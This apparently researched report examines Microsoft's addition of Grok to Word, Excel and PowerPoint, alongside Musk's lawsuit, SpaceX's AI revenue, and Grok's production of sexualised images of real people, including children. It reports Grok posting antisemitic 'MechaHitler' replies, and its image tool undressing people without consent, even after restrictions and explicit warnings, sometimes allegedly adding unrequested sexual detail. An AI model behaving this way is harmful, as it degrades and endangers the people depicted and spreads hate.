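Microsoft had offered Grok to customers for almost 16 months before it put the model in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It offered Grok first to software developers, then to companies that build their own AI agents, and then to office staff. SpaceXAI, Musk's company, probably earns very little from the Office preview so far. It gains more by reaching businesses that can try Grok without signing a contract with it.

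| Date | Model and product | Who could use it | Known checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on Azure AI Foundry | Azure customers | Microsoft ran the models itself |
| Summer 2025 | Grok 4 on Azure AI Foundry | A handful of customers | Weeks of safety testing, then a private preview |
| February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio | US organisations with early access | Text only, off by default |
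| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 in GitHub Copilot | Subscribers to five plans | Off by default for organisations |

### Grok 3 on Azure

Microsoft announced the first of these at Build, its developer conference, in May 2025. Customers could run Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini, and Microsoft would host the models and bill customers for them, according to Axios' *Microsoft will host Elon Musk's Grok in its cloud*. Grok joined a catalogue of about 1,900 models, so its inclusion was not a strong endorsement.

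Satya Nadella personally pushed for the deal, though, and Grok 3 was ready just in time for the conference's first day, according to Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Musk, who was suing Microsoft at the time, appeared during Nadella's keynote and talked about his early days as a Microsoft intern.

### Why did Microsoft hold back Grok 4?

On 8 July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies on X. One user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with an account that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." In other replies it called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were often behind hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

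xAI apologised on 12 July. It blamed a change to the software that fed instructions and posts to Grok on X, and said the underlying model was not the cause. For about 16 hours, the change had brought outdated instructions into use. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore echoed users with extremist views. xAI said it had removed the old code and redesigned the system, and it promised to publish the new system prompt.

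If that explanation is complete, the fault should not have carried over to Azure, where customers write their own instructions and Grok doesn't reply to strangers on X. But it also means that a few sentences of instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, so Microsoft had good reason to test how Grok responded to others.

Warren reported that the posts set off "alarm bells" inside Microsoft, which was about to launch Grok 4 on Azure. Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models as soon as they come out, but it spent July red-teaming Grok 4, or attacking the model to find safety and security problems. One of Warren's sources called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a handful of customers.

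Warren's sources are anonymous, and Microsoft refused to give him a statement from a named spokesperson. The test results aren't public, so it is unclear whether the problems involved hate speech, security or something else. Microsoft offered Grok 4 more widely on Azure in late September 2025 but didn't make clear what had improved.

### From programmers to office staff

Microsoft also owns GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, whose assistant, GitHub Copilot, is a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. GitHub began a public preview of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, on 26 August 2025, according to *All updates* (2025), a digest of GitHub's announcements. That was less than three weeks after Warren's report on Grok 4. GitHub may have been willing to move faster because a coding model is less likely to generate text about subjects such as Hitler.

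Grok came to Copilot Studio next, in February 2026, for US organisations in early access whose administrators opted in. Microsoft had less control there than over Grok 3 on Azure, because xAI ran the model itself. Microsoft said that every model in Copilot Studio goes through security, safety and quality evaluations before rollout, but it gave no results for Grok. It also told customers that their existing agents would keep running as before if they did nothing.

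The companies worked together more quickly on GitHub's later releases. Grok 4.5 reached GitHub Copilot on 28 July 2026, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 in GitHub Copilot* (2026), 20 days after its release. Grok 4.6 arrived two days after its release. GitHub probably had that model before the public did, though it may just have worked very fast.

GitHub (2026) offered Grok 4.6 to individual customers on its Pro, Pro+ and Max plans and to organisations on Business and Enterprise, whose administrators had to turn it on. In GitHub's internal tests, Grok did well on coding from a command line and especially well on long tasks. GitHub's notice lists no excluded countries and doesn't mention safety tests.

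The Office preview opened 29 days later. By then Microsoft had supplied Grok to paying customers for more than a year, but mostly for technical work. Programmers can run code to see whether it fails, but a false statement in a Word report may go unnoticed, so Microsoft still had much to learn from the preview.

### What did Musk accuse Microsoft of?

Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of breaking a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He also named Microsoft as a defendant, alleging that it aided and abetted a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

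A charitable trust is a legal duty to use money or property for a charitable purpose. Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had violated this duty by building a for-profit business. He said Microsoft had helped them by investing $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 to 2023, according to the Miami Herald.

Musk sought about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for an OpenAI nonprofit, DW reported. Other reports put the figure at $134 billion. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. That demand may have mattered even more than the money to Microsoft, which owns about a quarter of the business.

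On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jurors never had to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, and no court has ruled on that allegation.

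Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)). His chances look poor because, as the judge pointed out, when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on the facts. If he did win, the accusation against Microsoft could come back. Federal appeals often take more than a year, so the dispute is probably still open in December 2026, although there seems to be no public news of it since May.

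The lawsuit doesn't seem to have stopped the two companies from doing business. Grok arrived on Azure, in GitHub Copilot and in Copilot Studio while Musk's claim against Microsoft was still undecided. The simplest explanation is that both sides wanted the sales and treated the lawsuit separately. Warren wrote that Microsoft was keen to become the host for everyone's AI models, and that xAI wanted direct access to Microsoft's business customers.

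### Partners that also compete

SpaceXAI sells several products that compete with Microsoft's. Its Excel plug-in does some of the same work as Copilot. It also developed Grok 4.5 with Cursor, a coding tool that competes with GitHub Copilot and that SpaceX has since bought. Programmers can therefore use Grok through GitHub Copilot or Cursor, and SpaceXAI presumably keeps more of the money when they use Cursor.

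SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla are developing a system called Macrohard, a joke on Microsoft's name. It is supposed to operate computers as people do and take over work ranging from coding to "entire business processes", according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public. If Macrohard works as planned, it will compete with Copilot for office tasks.

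SpaceX also earns money from Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok in Copilot's model picker. *SpaceX's IPO*, by The Innovation Attorney, reports that Anthropic rents computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029. Claude's popularity with Copilot users helps Anthropic pay that rent.

### How much could SpaceXAI earn from Copilot?

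SpaceX's AI business, which includes X as well as Grok, has grown enormously in 2026:

| Period | AI revenue | SpaceX's total revenue | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $18.7 billion | 17% |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | $4.7 billion | 17% |
| April to June 2026 | $2.6 billion | $7.8 billion | 33% |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | $14.6 billion | 52% |

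The figures up to March come from the June filing, and the later ones come from Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

Much of the growth came from renting out computers. In the second quarter, one unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about $1.5 billion, or almost 60% of the AI revenue if the customer paid only for computing.

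Advertising brought in $538 million of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter. The other $7.02 billion came from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines AI products with rented computing (EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026)). Anthropic's contract alone would account for $3.75 billion of that at its full monthly rate. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and greater adoption of Grok, but didn't say how much each added.

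Income from Copilot is therefore impossible to find in the accounts, but a rough calculation gives an idea of its size. The earlier example of 40 long tasks a month came to $9.20 per user at Grok 4.6's list price. On that basis, SpaceXAI would earn:

| Copilot users who choose Grok | SpaceXAI's income per quarter | Compared with $7.02 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | $2.8 million | 0.04% |
| 1 million | $27.6 million | 0.4% |
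| 30 million | $828 million | 12% |

The last row assumes nearly every paid Copilot seat uses Grok, which is far from true. Grok would have to become a default model to earn SpaceXAI a significant amount.

Even the figure in the first row may be too high. Microsoft hasn't said how many organisations have turned Grok on or how many requests it handles, and 100,000 regular users would be a lot for a preview that is off by default. Microsoft probably also negotiated a discount, or it may pay a fixed fee rather than per request. SpaceXAI also has to pay to run the computers that answer the requests.

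The price is clearer in GitHub Copilot, where customers pay for Grok based on usage, at SpaceXAI's list price. GitHub's share of that revenue isn't known.

### Why are Microsoft's customers valuable?

Grok has many users, but few of them pay. About 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, including those built into X. The whole AI business had only 6.3 million paying subscribers, according to The Innovation Attorney, which also reports that SpaceX didn't separate Grok subscriptions from other revenue or disclose what developers pay to use its models. That analysis warrants some caution because it puts AI at 6.7% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, while the company's own figures give 17%.

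Businesses are an obvious source of more paying users. SpaceX's June filing lists several products for them, including Grok Business, Grok Enterprise and a version for governments. It also describes plans for a specialised sales force and for engineers who would work in customers' offices. Microsoft already has this kind of operation, which takes years to build.

Microsoft's customers also don't have to review SpaceXAI's contract or set up separate billing. This particularly helps SpaceXAI because a cautious legal department might refuse to deal with the company at all.

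The customers still belong to Microsoft, however. It sets the price and can remove Grok from the menu, and SpaceXAI probably can't train its models on customers' documents. An employee who likes Grok in Excel might persuade their company to buy Grok Business too, but there is no evidence yet that this happens.

### Does the deal make Grok more credible?

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026, three months before the Office preview. The company had planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each. It told investors that most of its future value would come from AI, according to The Next Web, so doubts about Grok also raised doubts about SpaceX's value.

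Some investors had those doubts. In August, Cory Johnson of Epistrophy Capital Research said that SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed in a very competitive market. He thought renting it out was good in the short run but a weaker business in the long term (Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026)). Johnson's explanation is plausible but incomplete, since SpaceX had also told investors it intended to sell spare capacity to a few outside customers.

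Opinion had already begun to shift by then. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Peers wrote with some surprise in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that SpaceX's AI unit was releasing products "of value to businesses".

Grok's place beside GPT and Claude in Excel supports that more favourable view, because it shows that Microsoft considers Grok good enough to try with customers. Musk publicised it on X within hours. The endorsement is still modest, since most organisations have to turn the preview on themselves. Microsoft gave Claude a much stronger endorsement by offering it by default outside Europe.

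The preview had been open for less than three weeks when SpaceX's third quarter ended, so Office contributed almost nothing to the increase in Grok adoption that the company reported. The results for October to December will be the first to cover a full quarter of Grok in Office, but investors won't be able to see Copilot's effect in them unless SpaceX starts to report Grok's sales separately from its computing rentals.

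## What did Grok's image generator do, and how did authorities respond?

From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok to undress or sexualise real people in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly in reply. Most of the people pictured were women and girls, and some were children. The pictures were nonconsensual sexual imagery, meaning sexualised images or video of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. xAI restricted the feature in January 2026, but later tests showed that the restrictions often failed.

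Most of this was public before Microsoft put Grok in Office. The main developments since 12 September are new lawsuits and a more detailed study of the abuse. In Office, Grok appears to handle only text and edits.

### How did the abuse spread?

Grok has had an image generator since August 2024. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that X users were getting it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. That summer, xAI released a "Spicy" mode for pornographic content. In December it added a feature that edits existing photographs, as Jaruszewski reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026). By the end of the month, sexualising strangers' photos had become a trend on X.

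Some of the requests were meant to humiliate as well as sexualise. Users asked for bruises and blood, and Jaruszewski described pictures of well-known women in bikinis with swastikas. Ashley St. Clair, a right-wing influencer who has a child with Musk, criticised Grok publicly, and the abuse of her photos then increased. Users sexualised a picture of her at age 14, which she said X took 12 hours to remove.

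Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl, describes a similar experience in a lawsuit she filed in November. She alleges that X users prompted Grok under a photo she had posted, and that it replied with sexualised images of her, some without her hijab. She says that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else (Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). No court has ruled on her allegations.

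### Why was it so easy?

The main reason was that xAI had built the image editor into a social network. Before that, someone who wanted to make such a picture had to find a specialised tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private and publish it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that Grok on X combined all four steps in one public exchange. The photo was often already on X, and Grok posted the edited image in its reply.

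The feature didn't check whether the person in the photo had agreed to the edit or notify them of it. A woman could learn of an edited picture of herself only by seeing it or hearing about it, and by then other users might have copied it.

xAI also gave Grok permissive instructions, according to lawyers for Jess Asato, a British Labour MP who is suing the company. They cite system instructions that allegedly told Grok there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content" and that it should "assume good intent". They also allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details that users hadn't requested (Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026)). If a court accepts the second allegation, it will be harder for the company to place all the blame on users.

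Few people at xAI worked on preventing this, with only two or three on Grok's safety team for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Late that year, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users, by one outside estimate. X presumably had its own moderators, but they would mostly have dealt with pictures after Grok posted them.

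### How many images did Grok make?

The first figures came from reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and Fortune and from two nonprofit groups, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. They measured different things:

| Published by | Period | What the analysis covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 10 minutes on 2 January | Requests to Grok | 102 attempts to put women in bikinis |
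| Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images Grok made for users | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour |
| Fortune | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 Grok images | 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| AI Forensics | Before 7 January | 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app | Almost 10% showed very young-looking, photorealistic people in sexual acts |
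| Center for Countering Digital Hate | The weeks after the December update | Grok images on X | Millions of sexualised images of real people |

The Reuters count is equivalent to about 600 requests an hour, less than a tenth of Bloomberg's rate. The two figures are compatible because Reuters counted only one kind of request over a very short period, while Bloomberg's figure covers a wider range of images three days later. News coverage may also have drawn in more users by then.

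Bloomberg's rate also makes the Center's much larger figure believable. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have made about 161,000 a day and more than two million in two weeks. But both figures are estimates, and nobody outside the company has a full count.

The number of images showing children is even less certain. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but that figure comes from the Center's research and is safer to treat as an estimate than as a minimum. In the Fortune analysis, 2% of the 20,000-image sample is 400 images, but some may show 18-year-olds, who are adults. Thirty of them showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes, which would mean about 1,500 such pictures per million images.

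The AI Forensics result is the most disturbing. It concerns Grok's website and app, where WIRED found far more graphic material than on X. The 800 items weren't a random sample, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to everything Grok made there.

### The largest study of the abuse

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology give the most careful estimate for the period after xAI's January restrictions. They used ten accounts to collect Grok's recent public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. An AI model then flagged likely cases, and a person checked each one.

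| Step | Conversations |
|---|---:|
| Collected from X | 2,039,067 |
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 |
| The images were still available | 50,041 |
| The AI model flagged the conversation | 2,643 |
| A person confirmed it | 1,526 |
| The user was asking about someone else | 1,469 |

In about 3% of the image conversations, Grok sexualised a real person. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these cases lowers the share from 3.05% to 2.94%.

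The true share could be somewhat higher. X may have removed some of the missing images for breaking its rules. The researchers also checked only 100 of the conversations that the AI model had cleared. If the model missed 1% of those it cleared, the study would have overlooked about 470 cases, and the share would be 4%. The sample covers only public replies, so it leaves out images that people made privately in the app.

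Women were the main targets, as 81% of the people in the confirmed cases looked feminine. The study classed 23% as private individuals, but this figure is much less reliable because its AI model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it.

The nine most active users accounted for about 20% of the confirmed cases in the sample, or some 34 each in 37 days. X had said in January that it permanently suspended accounts over illegal content. Not every sexualised picture is illegal, but suspending these nine accounts could have prevented those cases.

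The study came out in November, so Microsoft couldn't have read it before opening the preview.

### How did xAI respond?

xAI's first reply to several news organisations was an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Grok itself generated a reply about weaknesses in its safeguards, which some media quoted, but a chatbot's output isn't a company statement. On 2 January, Musk wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini.

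The company became more serious over the next two weeks:

- **By 5 January:** X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.
- **9 January:** Grok's account on X stopped posting generated images for users who didn't pay. They could still edit pictures with another button on X, or on Grok's website and app.
- **14 January:** Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Later that day, xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing.
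- **By 19 March:** The company had limited image generation on Grok's website and app to paying subscribers.

The protection announced in January depended partly on local law. Part of it blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing only "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

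Charging for the feature probably reduced the number of images, and payment details make users easier to identify. But the company also earned money from people who continued to misuse the feature.

In July, xAI sued a man in the United States, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes*, 2026). The lawsuit was one of the first of its kind by an AI company. It may deter some users, but it came half a year after the peak in such images and did not change how Grok worked.

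### Did the restrictions work?

The restrictions reduced what some users could do, but they didn't stop the abuse. CBS News reported on 26 January that X and Grok still let people digitally undress others without their consent. Especially bad for the company, Reuters found in early February that Grok continued to sexualise people even when the user had explicitly warned that the subject didn't consent.

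The Delft study then found new cases throughout its five weeks. It can't show how far the abuse had fallen since the peak, because it measures a share of conversations, while the best January figure is in images per hour.

In June, WIRED found dozens of nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities and an elected American official still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have been old, but the company had still failed to find and delete them five months after promising to deal with the problem.

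There doesn't seem to be a public test of the restrictions from after June. Grok may have improved since then, but nobody outside the company has shown that it has.

### Where do the official cases stand?

No regulator appears to have fined X or SpaceXAI over the images so far. The table shows what had happened by the time Microsoft opened its preview and what has changed since.

| Place | Main law | By 12 September 2026 | By early December 2026 |
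|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Digital Services Act | Investigation of X open | Still open |
| Ireland | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Investigation of X open | No decision reported |
| UK | Online Safety Act | Investigation of X open | Still open, but narrower |
| Canada | Privacy law | Regulator had found a breach | No change reported |
| US | Mainly state law | California investigating; Baltimore and several individuals suing | Virginia and Oregon also suing |
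| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Various | Had blocked Grok and restored it | No new block reported |

### The European Union

The European Commission opened its investigation in January. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms such as X must identify the serious risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

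Vergnolle examined how Grok and X are connected and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle's argument seems strong for the version that replies to posts on X, because X's users encounter it there and X publishes its pictures. Her argument is weaker for the standalone app. The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on 3 December.

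In the same week, an EU ban on AI tools for "nudification" took effect under the AI Act. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it hadn't yet enforced the old one.

The Commission has fined X €120 million, but for breaking transparency rules, not for the images. The United States is supporting Musk's attempt to overturn that fine (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

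Data protection law offers European authorities another approach. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* explains that regulators treated the pictures as a possible misuse of personal data as well as harmful content. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads on X for the EU, opened an investigation in February under four articles of the GDPR:

- Article 5, on the basic principles for using personal data
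- Article 6, on having a lawful reason to use it
- Article 25, on building data protection into a product
- Article 35, on assessing risks before starting

Articles 25 and 35 concern decisions a company makes before anyone uses its product. If X never properly assessed how the image editor might affect people in photographs, deleting the pictures later wouldn't correct that failure.

Italy's privacy regulator warned that the practice could also be criminal. Irish police had opened 244 investigations into Grok images by 3 March, about half concerning child sexual abuse material. French prosecutors were already investigating X over other matters and added sexual deepfakes to the case. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he didn't attend.

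### The United Kingdom

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its investigation into the company that runs X on 12 January. The investigation does not cover xAI, which makes Grok. Ofcom had also asked xAI how it was protecting British users, but decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, and many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside those categories (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

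In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with accounts of their own. The results don't appear to be public. On 9 September, three days before Microsoft's announcement, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Ofcom narrowed the X case on 14 October. It had found that some pornography on X was visible to users who hadn't proved they were adults, and X fixed this. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content and concentrated on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes this as a way to make faster progress, and the complaints about Grok's pictures remain in the case.

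Ofcom hasn't issued a provisional notice, in which it would formally accuse X of breaking the law. It plans another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigations on 3 February. They cover both X and xAI, so they could reach the model's maker, which Ofcom can't do.

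### Jess Asato's lawsuit

Asato filed her claim at the High Court in London on 3 June. She had campaigned against nudification apps, and the pictures of her appeared after she criticised Grok. The material included images of her in a bikini and a video that implied a sexual assault. She said X repeatedly rejected complaints about it and removed it only after a lawyer intervened.

She is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She wants damages, the deletion of every copy, and permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making images of her.

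The company, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, denied liability in a defence dated 29 October. Its lawyers said it had removed the images that broke its rules, including the video. They argued that reasonable people would see the remaining pictures as "fictitious and implausible", so Asato couldn't expect privacy in them. They also said the company didn't decide what users typed.

The first argument raises a difficult legal question because privacy law most obviously protects true facts about a person, and a fake picture doesn't reveal any about Asato's body. But a woman can suffer from a sexualised picture even if everyone knows it is fake, and Asato told WIRED that what mattered was "the lack of consent".

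The second argument looks weaker. According to Asato, the company admits that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from an account it controlled. If so, their requests don't fully explain the pictures. Reuters described the case as one of the first to test whether a company is liable for how it designed an AI system, so the court's decision could affect other AI companies.

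### Canada and the countries that blocked Grok

Canada's Privacy Commissioner has gone further than the European regulators. On 11 June, three months before the preview, the Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Members of Parliament also amended a criminal justice bill, C-16, to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" intimate images.

Three Asian countries acted much faster by blocking Grok:

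| Country | Blocked | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January |

The Philippines cited its laws on child pornography and cybercrime. Indonesia's communications minister called the images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia restored access after X added safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

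The blocks put immediate pressure on the company, but the governments may have lifted them too early. Reuters tested Grok in early February, around the time the last block ended, and found that it still produced sexualised images of people who hadn't consented.

Japan asked X to improve but had less power to enforce its request, because its AI Promotion Act relies on voluntary cooperation and contains no explicit penalties.

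### The United States

St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. She had considered using the Take It Down Act, a recent federal law against sharing intimate images without consent. Her case doesn't seem to have reached a judgment. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into CSAM. They want a court to ban Grok from producing such images.

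California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 state attorneys general told xAI on 23 January to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes. Baltimore sued in March under consumer protection law. All these actions were public months before Microsoft's announcement. On 3 September, nine days before the announcement, the Guardian covered a lawsuit that accuses xAI of using child sexual abuse material to train Grok. The allegation remains unproven.

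More lawsuits became public in November. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) described claims by several people that Grok created naked images from photos of them as children. Al-Khatahtbeh sued a week later.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states over the images. They accuse SpaceX of profiting from the feature and misleading people about its safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

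The states' claim about misleading statements depends on what the company told the public, so the company can't answer it with one of its main defences, which is to blame the people who typed the requests. The states would still have to prove that the company's assurances were false or misleading. The tests by Reuters and WIRED could help them do so.

### How much could the claims cost SpaceX?

Before going public in June, SpaceX estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million (roughly $525 million), according to Clubic. That is about a sixth of its AI revenue for 2025. Clubic's wording supports only an estimate of the risk, although some accounts say SpaceX has set the whole amount aside.

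The estimate predates the suits by Virginia, Oregon and Al-Khatahtbeh, so the risk may have grown. In October, before Virginia sued, SpaceX told investors that the state was considering legal action.

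## Should Microsoft have adopted Grok?

The main objection to Microsoft's decision is its choice of SpaceXAI as a partner. There is little evidence so far that Grok does harm in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. But when Microsoft began offering Grok to office staff, SpaceXAI still hadn't shown that it could stop people from using its image generator to make nonconsensual sexual imagery. Microsoft's controls do much more to prevent harm in its own apps than to prevent misuse of SpaceXAI's image generator.

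### Who has criticised the decision?

Very few people seem to have criticised Microsoft's adoption of Grok specifically. Among commentators on Microsoft, Anderson came closest, with a headline saying that the fit "still feels off", which is milder than saying Microsoft should have refused.

Christian Buckley of buckleyPLANET directed his criticism more at Grok than at Microsoft. He wrote in November that Grok "carries more trust baggage than any other frontier model I can think of", but he also praised its speed, price and rapid improvement, and he left the choice to each company's IT department.

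News reports can make the protest seem wider than it was. The headline on EFE's report in El Día said Microsoft was adding Grok "despite" the controversy over nonconsensual images. The contrast is fair, but a news agency drew it, not a campaigner making a demand.

Microsoft staff have complained about AI more generally. Kanchwala's *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* describes an open letter in which current and former employees accuse the company of putting AI ahead of workers, customers and climate commitments. The letter gained attention after Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 people. It is mainly about morale and workload, so it is poor evidence of what employees think about Grok.

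The best-known critics of Grok have targeted its maker. If the British MP Jess Asato wins her lawsuit, for example, Microsoft won't have to do anything. Privacy International and the American states that have sued also focus on the image generator and the companies behind it.

Some critics have pressured companies that distribute Grok. In January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has campaigned to keep Grok out of federal agencies. Microsoft doesn't seem to have faced an equally prominent demand. One likely reason is that few people can use the preview, and none of them are customers in the EU or the UK, where regulators have been especially active. Large customers may also have objected privately to their Microsoft sales contacts.

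### Could Office become another tool for the abuse?

This would be the most serious objection, but it is the only one that depends on whether people can use Grok's image generator from Office. As far as anyone outside Microsoft can tell, they can't.

That could change, because Shintaku wrote that Microsoft was still evaluating whether to offer Grok in general Copilot Chat. People use chat to make and edit pictures as well as to write, so Microsoft would first have to be much clearer about Grok's image functions. Connecting Grok's image editor to Copilot without proof that the safeguards worked would be very hard to defend.

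Grok could still write sexual text about a real person, and there are no public figures on how often it would do so if Microsoft's filters failed.

The other objections would stand even if Grok never produced a single picture in Office.

### Does the preview reward SpaceXAI's failures?

A place beside GPT and Claude gives SpaceXAI credibility and a way to reach businesses, though probably little money yet. Microsoft gave it that place while the problem of sexualised deepfakes from its image generator persisted. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found a breach of privacy law on 11 June, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) appeared the next day, three months before the preview.

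The usual reply is that Grok in Office is a different product because it works under Microsoft's "system prompts and enterprise guardrails", as Windows Central called them.

This is a good answer for a customer who worries about what Grok will put in a Word document, but it doesn't help a woman whose photograph Grok has altered to show her undressed. She objects to how the company behaved, and the preview gives the company no obvious reason to behave better.

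Microsoft could also argue that refusing would not have kept Grok out of Word. SpaceXAI's own Word add-in, available through Microsoft's marketplace, can search the web, rewrite paragraphs and build whole documents. An employee who wants Grok is arguably better off with the Copilot version, because Microsoft's contract covers the data. But Microsoft runs the marketplace, so the add-in isn't outside its control. Listing an add-in is also a much weaker endorsement than putting Grok in Copilot's menu.

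Another reply is that people have misused many companies' image tools, including Microsoft's. If Microsoft refused every supplier whose products someone had abused, Copilot would have very few models left. It is fairer to judge a supplier by what it did after learning of the abuse. SpaceXAI does badly by that standard, because its restrictions came in stages and journalists kept finding ways around them.

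As a middle course, Microsoft could have kept testing Grok internally and opened the preview only after an independent test showed that the image restrictions worked. Customers would have lost little in the meantime, since they already had GPT and Claude. SpaceXAI would have had a commercial reason to fix the problem. Microsoft may have asked for something like this in private, but there is no public sign of it.

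### How much has Microsoft shown of its testing?

Grok's developer had a very small safety team in 2025 and released Grok 4.6 without a model card. These are good reasons to check Grok's text more thoroughly than that of a more careful supplier. The problems with its image editor are also relevant, because the same managers decide how many people work on safety, when a product is ready and what to tell the public. But a bad image editor doesn't prove that Grok writes bad reports, since making pictures and writing text are different tasks and may use separate models.

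Microsoft says it does check, through the tests and Responsible AI review that Quintet reported in September. "Responsible AI" is Microsoft's name for its principles on issues such as fairness, safety and privacy, and its internal procedures for applying them. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published any results for Grok.

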